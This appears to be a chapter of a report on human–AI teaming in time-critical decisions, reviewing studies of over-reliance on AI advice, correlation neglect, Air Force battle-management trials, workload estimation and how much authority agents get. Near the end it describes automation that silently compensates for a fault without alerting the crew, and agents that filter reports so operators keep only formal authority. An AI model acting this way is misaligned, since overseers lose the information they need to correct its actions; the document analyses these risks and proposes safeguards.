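An expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30 percent of the way. This weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues used a regression instead. They found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

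The experts did better overall with the AI, but experts who had been right on their own sometimes switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice, at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. The figures also cannot show whether the AI changed what the experts saw or only the number they wrote down.

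Swaroop and colleagues tested time pressure on a task anyone could learn, in which participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people worked with timers on the screen for half of the session. They did not follow poor advice significantly more often when the timers were on (*p* = 0.13). However, people kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, which made it harder to compare work with and without them.

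In the second experiment, 316 people therefore worked either with timers throughout or with none. This time, people who saw the advice before deciding followed poor recommendations significantly more often under time pressure (*p* = 0.008). In the first experiment, people kept hurrying after the time pressure ended, so an operator might also keep accepting advice quickly in the quiet period after a busy one.

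Swaroop and colleagues report that earlier work by Cao and colleagues found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance on advice, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure came. *From 911 to Hospital* reviews research that may explain why. People with little time to look at a problem before the advice arrives rely on it more, perhaps because they have no view of their own to compare it with. Having enough time after the advice arrives makes people less likely to accept it blindly.

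Shaw and Nave (2026) later ran three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Correct advice offset some of the accuracy lost to the time limit, while wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without the limit.

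If the gains and losses in the first experiment stayed the same, a chatbot would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Most agents would easily exceed that threshold, so relying on them is usually sensible. But the calculation weights all errors equally, and an officer who wrongly fires on an airliner cannot make up for it with several correct decisions.

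### The 2008 test of R-CAST

The R-CAST researchers studied over-reliance directly in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008). They formed sixty teams, each with one human operator and two agents. Each team detected and responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios, for a total of 360 runs, twice as many as in the command-post experiment. After each scenario, the operators rated their workload and answered questions that tested their situation awareness.

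Fan and colleagues were interested in systematic failures, in which an agent goes wrong repeatedly for the same reason. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. Operators' knowledge of the agent's reliability and the share of tasks on which it was unreliable also significantly affected their trust, which the researchers inferred from the team's performance and from how operators corrected bad recommendations. They concluded that even a minimal basis for knowing when to trust the agent led to better decisions about using it and better situation awareness.

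The abstract gives the direction of these effects but no error rates, so it does not show what share of bad decisions a warning would prevent. The measure of trust is also indirect. An experienced operator who trusts the agent may still correct its recommendation because he knows more about battlefield threats. Operators who accept fewer bad recommendations may have better judgment, or they might just accept fewer recommendations of any kind.

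Even so, the result suggests that the officers in the command post would have missed fewer schools and hospitals if someone had told them that the agent ignored the age of its data.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In the RPD model, an expert who does not recognise a situation stops to diagnose it, often by building a story. The expert first has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar, and advice that looks like an answer could prevent that.

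In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested something similar in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

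| Experiment | Declined, no money at stake: without AI | With AI | Declined, money at stake: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminded of the payments at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

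With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5 percent of the answers right, and people with it got 9.2 percent. The advice therefore replaced correct answers as well as "I don't know" with wrong ones, for a net loss of about two thirds of the correct answers. People with the AI were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it.

Money made people consult the AI less, but they still rarely declined. In the second experiment, the published rates imply that people with the AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 8 cents. Both groups could have avoided any loss by declining every time.

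The participants were members of the public answering film trivia, and nobody has shown that the effect would be as large if the AI were usually right. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest. A fire commander also has much stronger reasons to admit ignorance than a participant who might save ten cents by doing so.

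But agents that match situations to stored experience have a weakness that could produce the same effect. R-CAST's counting rule can select an experience when only one cue has been confirmed, so the agent may recommend a plan just when the operator should be looking for a new explanation. If an agent had labelled the Iranian fighters as attackers in 1988, the cruiser captain who held his fire might have stopped looking for other explanations before he thought of harassment.

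A developer could have the agent report that no stored experience fits when it finds fewer than a set number of confirmed cues. This might encourage the operator to start building a story, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that reports that it has no answer.

### Two opinions from the same evidence

An operator may also treat the agent's agreement as a second opinion when it only repeats the first. Suppose an officer thinks an approaching aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. The aircraft does not answer the radio, which he considers four times as likely if it is hostile, and it is climbing, which he considers six times as likely if it is harmless. If these signs are independent, the odds that it is hostile are 4 to 6, a probability of 40 percent.

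The agent now reports a threat at odds of 4 to 1, based only on the missing radio reply. The officer has already counted that reply, so he should stay at 40 percent. If he treats the report as new evidence, he multiplies his odds of 4 to 6 by four and arrives at 16 to 6, or 73 percent, although he has learned nothing new about the aircraft.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at MIT, analyse it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

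λ = shared cues / all the AI's cues

In the example, λ is 1, because the agent's only cue is one the officer already has. A person who ignores the overlap combines the two readings as

combined reading = own reading + β × AI's reading

where each reading is the logarithm of the odds and β is the person's trust in the AI. At full trust, β is 1. When λ is greater than 1 − β/2, giving such a person a more capable AI can make their decisions worse, because they have more evidence to count twice. At full trust, this can happen once the person already has more than half of the AI's cues.

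Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, calls the result "just an echo chamber" in a November 2026 WebWire press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. But the formula for accuracy suggests that the average harm is modest. If an operator who would be right 80 percent of the time alone fully trusts an agent that has only evidence he already holds, his accuracy falls to about 78.6 percent at worst. The effect on confidence can be much larger, as the jump from 40 to 73 percent shows, and a more confident officer has less reason to send an aircraft for a closer look.

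The researchers applied their model to records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was fairly small, so the data provided only weak evidence of how well people allowed for it. The evidence that people neglect overlap comes mainly from earlier experiments on how people combine information from several sources.

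Overlap would probably be much greater for an agent built from interviews with experts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows why a bigger store of experience need not reduce overlap. Suppose there are 100 warning signs of a dangerous fire, and the officers in one fire service know 60 of them. An agent that learns signs at random from all 100 will have an expected overlap of 60 percent, whether it learns 20 signs or 80. If the agent learns only from interviews with those officers, every sign it learns comes from their 60. It can remind a hurried officer of a sign he has forgotten, but it can't supply a sign that no officer in the service knows.

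An agent that learned from the officers may also have learned their mistakes. At the fertiliser site in West, Texas, if an agent built from the crews' experience of past fires had recommended the same actions they chose, that would have been very weak evidence that the crews were right.

The value of agreement can be calculated for a simple choice between two answers. Suppose the operator and the agent are each wrong 10 percent of the time:

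| Relation between their errors | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 81% | 1.2% |
| The agent makes half of the operator's errors | 5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| Identical | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Agreement between the agent and the operator cuts the risk of a mistake from 10 percent to 1.2 percent when their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it when their errors are all the same. The agent's overall accuracy is 90 percent in every row, so a developer who tests the agent alone would not detect the difference and would have to compare its mistakes with those of the people who will use it.

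### Rejecting good advice

In the records that Kong and colleagues analysed, people mostly made the opposite error of trusting the AI too little. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a fully rational person would have. GPT-4o would have done better alone than the people it was helping. The researchers estimate that the right level of trust would have added about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and almost nothing for those using the weaker model.

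This seems inconsistent with the film experiments, where people gave up their own correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Those participants may have remembered the details only faintly, whereas many people can work out an answer to a multiple-choice question by reasoning. If that explains the difference, operators will rely on an agent most when they do not recognise the situation themselves. An agent built from the same kind of experience is also likely to be weakest then.

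Low trust can protect an operator who double-counts evidence. With β at 0.285, the level that Kong and colleagues measured, the agent's report would move the officer in the aircraft example from 40 percent to about 50 instead of 73. But if the report were based on evidence he had not seen, such as a new sensor reading, 73 percent would be correct, and his low trust would leave his estimate at about 50. The best level of trust therefore depends on whether the agent has evidence that the operator lacks, and he often can't tell this from the recommendation alone.

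Rare dangers produce a different kind of under-reliance. In the earlier example of a warning sign for explosive fires, an agent that raised an alarm whenever it detected the sign would give about 55 false alarms for every real one. A commander who learned to ignore the alarm would nearly always be right, but would send his crew into the fires that explode.

Seeing a mistake may also affect an operator's later trust. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study of whether people who saw a robot make an error would consider it less reliable even when they could see its reasoning. The article's title suggests that they did.

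Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts relied less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but could make their decisions worse when it is right. The AI generally improved performance in that study, so some of the experts may have trusted it too little.

### Remedies and the time they take

Telling operators about an agent's known limits takes little time during an emergency because they can learn the limits beforehand. The 2008 study supports this remedy but doesn't give the size of its effect. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) cites what appears to be that study and adds that too much information about an agent's errors can quickly overload people.

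Daronnat and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the limits worth stating are the predictable ones. Thirty people defended cities from falling missiles while an agent helped aim the gun. Some agents always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while others missed in random directions. The researchers matched the agents so both kinds hit equally often when they worked alone. People performed better and felt less mental strain with the predictable agents, presumably because they could learn to correct for the error.

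A warning that an agent is "right 80 percent of the time" doesn't help the operator choose which advice to check, so he still has to check all of it or none. The officers in the command post could have made better use of a warning that the ticked boxes may be up to 15 seconds out of date, because they would have known to check the boxes for moving crowds.

Whether showing the evidence behind a recommendation helps operators depends on how the system presents that evidence. A fluent argument for one answer may not help them spot a mistake. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, so overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

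The navy's basis for assessment module helped in a different way, by listing evidence on both sides. An agent could also mark the cues that the operator has already seen, so that he would know when its agreement added no new evidence. This would directly address double-counting, but nobody appears to have measured its effect. Exploring the evidence may slow operators down. In Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles, people who explored the evidence took about 20 seconds longer than those who only received a recommendation.

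Delaying the advice until the operator has made a first decision gives the clearest trade-off. These are results under time pressure from the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, where a second-best medicine earned half a point:

| Advice | Average score | Followed poor advice | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | – | 41 seconds |
| Before the first decision | 0.72 | 56% | 39 seconds |
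| After the first decision | 0.75 | 42% | 56 seconds |

In the second experiment, people under time pressure again followed poor advice less often when it came afterwards (*p* = 0.04) and took longer (*p* = 0.02). Their accuracy did not differ significantly. At the speeds in the table, a person would complete 7.7 puzzles in five minutes and score about 5.5 points with early advice, compared with 5.4 puzzles and about 4.0 points with delayed advice.

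Delaying every recommendation would therefore be a poor choice for an operator with a queue of similar tasks. A delay makes more sense before an irreversible decision. An extra 17 seconds is about 8 percent of the time the officers on the Vincennes had. A delay can also encourage under-reliance, because experts may pay less attention to advice that contradicts an answer they have already worked out.

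Training operators on an agent's failures is harder to assess. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 450 people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This reduced their acceptance of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment does not show how much people learned from seeing the failures. In the film experiments, payment without training raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI from 11 to 16 percent in one case and from 7 to 14 percent in another. Part of the problem, then, is that people do not bother to check. Operators responsible for lives may already check more carefully.

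An organisation's training can matter as much as its software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the navy's AEGIS. The report finds that training, procedures and policies influence whether operators defer too much to automation.

Training takes no time from the emergency, and it can show operators failures that they would seldom see at work. If an agent gives 20 recommendations per shift and makes one serious mistake in 200, an operator will meet such a mistake about once in ten shifts. An instructor could present ten in an afternoon. But operators who see a failure every few minutes in training may come to expect failures that often at work, and reject good advice. The exercises would need to include plenty of correct recommendations, and instructors would need to score operators both on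 accepting wrong advice and on rejecting good advice.

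## Matching the agent's speed to the operator's

Training can teach operators what an agent gets wrong, but they still need time to check each piece of advice. A faster agent does not give them that time, and can use it up by producing more to read. Suppose an agent takes *a* seconds to produce *n* options, and the operator takes *r* seconds to check each one. If the operator checks them all, the agent speeds up the decision only when

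*a* + *n* × *r* < *t*

where *t* is the time the operator would have taken alone. With ten options after eight seconds, and five seconds to check each, the total is 58 seconds. A planner who would otherwise have needed 16 minutes saves a great deal. A fire commander who would have given an order within 40 seconds loses 18, and the officers in the fireground study made 78 percent of their decisions in under a minute.

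A fast agent can also get in the way when it shares the physical work. A cook who goes to put an onion in a pot may find that the agent has already filled it. By the time the cook has a new plan, the agent may have changed the state of the kitchen again.

### The same AI at two speeds

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested the effect of an AI partner's speed in Overcooked, a game in which two players make onion soup together against the clock. They trained an AI by having it play with copies of itself. In the first study, it acted on every frame. In the second, they slowed the same AI by spacing its actions at intervals taken from games between people. The final samples were 91 people who played with the fast version, 85 who played with the slow one, and 62 all-human pairs.

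The researchers measured complementarity, the number of soups a mixed team delivered divided by the number delivered by the better of the all-human and all-AI teams. A value above 1 would mean the mixed team beat both.

| | AI at native speed | AI at human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within the team (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Division of work | The person did more of every job | The AI did more with onions, the person more with plates and deliveries |

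Slowing the AI reduced the problem, but mixed teams did significantly worse than pairs of people at both speeds.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 also overstates the improvement, because slowing the AI lowered the standard of comparison. All-AI teams did far better than all the others at native speed, but no better than people at human pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human pairs deliver 10 soups, fast AI pairs 40 and slow AI pairs 10. If a mixed team goes from 5.2 soups to 7.5, its complementarity rises nearly sixfold, from 0.13 to 0.75, but it delivers only 44 percent more soup. The more even division of work is stronger evidence of improved coordination, since it does not depend on how well all-AI teams do.

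Roessling and colleagues note that they trained the AI only with partners that made decisions as often as it did, so the fast version had no experience with a partner as slow as a person. Their proposed next experiment is to train an AI with partners of many speeds, which might let it cope with a slow partner while still acting quickly itself. Until someone runs that experiment, the result does not show that speed alone caused the trouble.

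Slowing an agent down also has a drawback outside a kitchen. An agent that waited as long as a person would before passing on a missile warning would be easier to follow but less useful. It makes more sense to let the agent calculate at full speed and control how much of the result reaches the operator, and when.

### Six thousand options in an hour

The US Air Force has tested much faster software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building tools that help battle managers choose a weapon system for a target. The choice can involve several aircraft, such as two that carry weapons and a third that gathers intelligence.

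According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 solutions per problem. An operator working through the same problems in an hour would have about three minutes for each. At five seconds per solution, the operator could read 36 of the 300, or 12 percent, in that time. Reading all 300 would take 25 minutes.

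Operators did not have to read every option, because the tools ranked them by how well they suited the situation and the commander's intent. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) adds that the tools often gave reasons for the ranking. The operator's result then depends mostly on the first few options, and the other 290 or so matter only if the ranking is wrong or the situation changes.

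Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, said the software took roughly eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, which makes the software about 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, called it "sixteen-fold faster". Claude counted ten options from the software and three from people, while Ohlund reported a thirtyfold increase in options. They may have been describing different tools, or Ohlund's figure for speed may include the operator's part of the work, but the reason is unclear from the published accounts.

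Ohlund said that the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 300 contains about 90 bad options. Claude's example of a bad option was a weapon with an infrared sensor, recommended without regard to cloud. A fault like this may make every infrared weapon on the list wrong on the same day, so an operator who rejects the first one may find another just below it.

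### Plans in under a minute

DASH 3, in September 2025, set a harder task. American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action, for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, gives these results:

| | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
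| Plans that were viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

With 18 minutes saved, a crew could spend five testing the plan and still finish in about a third of the usual time.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the people often forgot it under pressure. The company with the 97 percent result had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could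 use, so human preparation contributed to that score.

The 97 percent also comes from the best system, and officials gave no figures for the others. They also did not report the quality of the plans that crews chose with the software's help, which would be the best measure of the team. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand, so the score is weak evidence that developers had fixed mistakes like the one about cloud. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

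In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tools in a trial called MASH. One identified what was present, the next matched weapons or other resources to it, and the last produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per task, which suggests that people still did much of the work. The full analysis was not yet complete.

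Connecting tools also increases the chance of an error. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. A person who checks the first result can stop a mistake from reaching the other two tools, but only if the software waits for the check.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the research lead as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. The article includes no measurements of workload, speed or accuracy.

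### One workable option or three hundred

Air Force officials do not describe any of these systems as RPD agents. The systems generate many options and rank them, while an expert in Klein's model looks for a second option only if the first fails.

An operator can still use a ranked list in this way, by testing the top option and moving down only when it fails. If each option has a probability *v* of being valid, and the operator always spots an invalid one, they will test 1/*v* options on average. That is 1.4 options at 70 percent and just over one at 97 percent. At 30 seconds per test, the operator would decide in about 43 and 31 seconds respectively, however long the list is. This calculation assumes independent errors, so it would be too optimistic on the cloudy day.

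A longer list helps most when the operator does not know what is possible. One sergeant in DASH 2 said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Similarly, the commander on the highway overpass failed to think of a plain rope. According to Ohlund, producing many plans also lets a commander keep several open while the situation develops.

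The RPD model describes how experienced people decide in familiar situations, but DASH 3 deliberately put people in unfamiliar ones. The DASH 3 results therefore do not show that an expert facing a routine air defence problem would benefit from hundreds of options. A single option with its expectancies might be more useful to that expert, who could test it at once and would know what to watch for afterwards.

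### Estimating how busy the operator is

Even single recommendations can arrive too fast for the operator if there are twelve targets, and an agent that gathers intelligence may add to the operator's workload. The agent needs an estimate of how much the operator can take in to adjust its pace.

The agent can estimate the operator's load from performance on a secondary task, such as the checkboxes in the command-post experiment. A single bad score may reflect only a brief interruption, such as a cough, so researchers often combine scores over time with a hidden Markov model. The model treats load as a state that can't be observed directly but changes gradually and affects the scores.

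Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator is either coping or overloaded, and has a 90 percent chance of staying in the same state from one step to the next. An overloaded operator gets a low score 60 percent of the time, and one who is coping gets one 20 percent of the time. If the agent's last estimate of the chance of overload was *b*, it first allows for a change of state:

*p* = 0.9 × *b* + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)

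After a low score, its new estimate is

*b*(new) = 0.6 × *p* / (0.6 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*))

If the estimated probability of overload starts at 10 percent, one low score raises it to 40 percent and a second raises it to 68 percent. An agent that responds only when overload is more likely than not would therefore wait for the second low score.

The five-level model by Fan and Yen, two of the R-CAST researchers, works on the same principle. They built it into a related system called SMMall. In their experiment, cells in a shared table flashed for two seconds at the start of each 15-second step. People had to mark those cells from memory, which was the secondary task, and send the new information to the teammates who needed it. The model's estimate of load can change by at most two levels per step, so it would take at least 30 seconds to catch up with an operator who went from almost idle to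 overloaded.

Teams that could see estimates of one another's load ended up with more information in common than teams that could not. The advantage grew when members could send more messages. However, because the software discarded messages to overloaded pairs, senders who followed the estimates would have wasted fewer messages even if the estimates were unrelated to how people felt.

Fan and Yen concede that validating the model is extremely difficult, because no one can reliably measure a person's true load. As indirect evidence, they report that people shared information less effectively as their estimated load rose, with a correlation of −0.948. They calculated this from just five data points, the averages at each load level, so it is little evidence of how accurately the model estimates an individual's load at a given moment.

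The number of levels is also a choice. *Learning cognitive load models* (2007) compared models with different numbers of hidden levels, trained on people's secondary-task scores, to find which kinds fitted best.

A secondary task takes attention from the main one. The checkboxes avoided this because they were part of the officer's job, but they stopped working as a gauge once the agent ticked them. An agent that takes over such a task needs another gauge.

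One alternative is to estimate workload from heart activity. Roy and Chanel describe a system that does this for an operator working with several drones. It treats the estimate as uncertain evidence, along with performance and the phase of the mission, when choosing how to interact. Carlon (2025) infers load from the way people plan, with no sensor or extra task. The model reliably recovered the right levels, but it was tested on simulated people, and real operators may plan badly for reasons that a simulation leaves out.

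### When the estimate is wrong

An agent holds back information the operator could have used if it overestimates their load, and sends more than they can absorb if it underestimates it. *Balancing the Mental Load*, by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel (2026), shows how a designer can build in a preference between these errors. In the study, an agent told people which wires to cut in a simulated bomb and chose how many, from three to ten, to give them to remember. The agent earned 100 points for matching the person's capacity, lost 50 for sending too many wires and lost 10 for sending too few.

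Suppose the agent is sure that a person can remember either six or seven wires, and puts the chance of seven at *q*. Sending seven is better when

100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q*

This is true when *q* is above about 58 percent, so the agent slightly favors sending less. If the two penalties were swapped, it would send seven wires whenever *q* was above 42 percent.

A preference for sending less information suits a memory game, where a shorter list does no harm, but it could be dangerous in a command post if the agent leaves out a report of a crowd moving towards a hospital. The operator may also take the agent's silence to mean that nothing has changed. A safer design would hold back only routine updates, always send urgent warnings, and show how many messages are waiting.

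Van Sinttruije and colleagues tested their agents on 120 people, 40 for each of two versions and 40 for a simple rule that added a wire after a correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. People made fewer errors overall with either agent than with the simple rule, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly. They did worse at first, however. The published regression for the version based on psychological theory implies these rates of correct answers:

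| | Simple rule | Agent that estimates capacity |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 75% | 41% |
| Last of 12 trials | 34% | 83% |

The agent began with no estimate of the person's capacity, so it may have started with too many wires, while the simple rule seems to have started with an easy three. The lines cross after about five trials. An emergency may be over before an agent has five chances to learn about its operator, so it would help to collect the estimates beforehand, in training.

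Matching the agent's speed to the operator's means keeping records of how individuals perform under pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, warn that monitoring workload can conflict with privacy, and recommend that teams agree in advance on how agents will share information and how independently they will act. They also suggest moving tasks as well as messages, so that software handles routine work when people are busy, and cite a study in a real command-and-control setting that found significant efficiency gains from this. Their guidelines come from earlier research and expert workshops, and they have not tested the full set on a working team.

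### Models that choose without generating text

In 2026, several companies released a new kind of fast model called a decision model. It receives a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. A language model, by contrast, normally writes its answer word by word, and may reason at length first. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three decision models in *Nudging Decision Models*: Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. They report that decision models are on average 8 to 19 times faster than language models and 60 to 280 times cheaper.

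In a mock online shop, the models made six purchases, each a choice between two products. A whole shopping trip took 5.8 seconds on average. With no prompting, the models chose the target product 47 to 49 percent of the time. When the shop had already selected that product, they kept it 97.5 to 99.9 percent of the time. When a label claimed it had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 75 to 96 percent of the time.

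Language models have a similar weakness. In an earlier version of the experiment, models set to reason at length kept the preselected product 86 percent of the time and followed the label 98 percent. The two products were ordinary alternatives, so keeping the default did no harm. Kaltenpoth and colleagues did not test whether a decision model would keep a clearly wrong default.

The result still matters for anyone using a fast model to check another agent's advice. If the first agent marks its preferred plan as selected, the second may approve it almost automatically, and the operator would see two systems agree. A developer could reduce this risk by presenting the plans to the second model in random order with nothing selected.

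Developers call these "System One" models, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. They do only part of what an expert does in the RPD model, because someone else must supply the options and the models do not simulate an action before choosing it. Their speed would also save an operator little time directly. In the example of ten options, a decision model that cut the agent's time from eight seconds to one would reduce the total from 58 seconds to 51, because the operator would still spend 50 seconds reading. The model could save more time by choosing which three options to show, which would reduce the total to 16 seconds, but the operator would then depend on it not to leave out the right one.

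## Who decides and who answers for the result

A model that picks which three of ten options to show the operator has already made part of the decision, even though the operator chooses among the three. An agent that holds a role in a team can go further and act without waiting for a reply. Someone still has to answer for what the agent does, so it matters what that person could see and how long they had to step in.

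### From showing evidence to acting alone

Suppose an agent is tracking an enemy unit that is approaching an airport, and a tank can stop it. A designer can give the agent more or less authority:

| What the agent does | What the operator sees | Time to intervene | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows evidence | The unit's position, heading and identity | Until it is too late to stop the unit | The tank stays where it is |
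| Recommends | A proposed attack, perhaps with reasons | Until it is too late to stop the unit | The tank stays where it is |
| Acts unless vetoed | A proposed attack and a countdown | The length of the countdown | The tank attacks |
| Acts and reports | A message that the tank has set off or fired | Only while someone can still call the tank back | The attack goes ahead |

The navy's display mostly showed evidence. The operations officer's R-CAST agent made recommendations about squads. In the 2005 airport experiment, the tank agent acted, and the experimenters did not let the person override it.

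If the operator is too busy to answer, an agent that only recommends actions does nothing, while an agent whose actions are open to veto goes ahead. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and is right about 90 of them. The operator has time to check 60, which include six of the ten mistakes, and judges them all correctly. If each action needs approval, the team carries out 54 right actions and no wrong ones, and misses 36 right ones. With a veto, it carries out all 90 right actions and four wrong ones. The veto gives the better result unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one. A veto may be enough for sending out a squad, which can turn round if it is heading to the wrong crowd, but may not be enough for launching a missile, which usually can't be called back.

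A countdown can also give the operator less time than it seems to. If three proposals arrive together, each with a 15-second countdown, and the operator needs eight seconds to check one, the agent will carry out two of them unchecked. A button that pauses all pending actions would help, if waiting is safe.

An agent that acts and reports can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an aircraft with ice on its wings. The automation corrects for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who may notice nothing until it nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but these alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

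*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust deals with systems that inform or recommend. When an agent acts, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted. Error rates measured with recommendations may therefore not apply to agents that act.

A single agent can have different degrees of authority for different tasks. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, rejects the common idea of levels of automation, in which people lose control as automation increases. A programmable thermostat, for example, gives a homeowner more control over the temperature. He also separates control by time frame. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, and airline managers plan maintenance week by week.

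Software could steer the tank from second to second while an officer in a command post chose its targets. Before the operation, when nobody is in a hurry, the commander could make the difficult judgment of which kinds of target the agent may act on alone. Neerincx and colleagues also include prepared routines in their guidelines for teams under time pressure. The prepared limits will not fit every situation, so someone still has to be able to change them.

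### An override the operator cannot use

According to Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, people must be able to see what an automated partner is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. An override button only lets them redirect it.

If the agent acting as intelligence officer wrongly records an activist as friendly, the operations officer's screen shows a crowd that a single squad can monitor, and the advising agent recommends a single squad. The officer can overrule this advice, but everything he can see supports it, and the information that would change his mind is in a database he relies on the intelligence agent to search.

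The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to approve a decision, from real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to managers who approve work done by AI. The operations officer in the example has formal authority, but the agents have most of the real authority.

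As one safeguard, a second person can read a random sample of the reports the agent holds back. Suppose the agent holds back 200 reports an hour, of which four matter, and the second person reads 20. The chance of finding at least one that matters is about 35 percent in an hour and 88 percent over five hours. This check would probably expose a bad filter within a shift, but too late for many of the decisions the filter affected. For those decisions, the officer needs a source that does not pass through the agent, such as a radio link to soldiers near the crowd.

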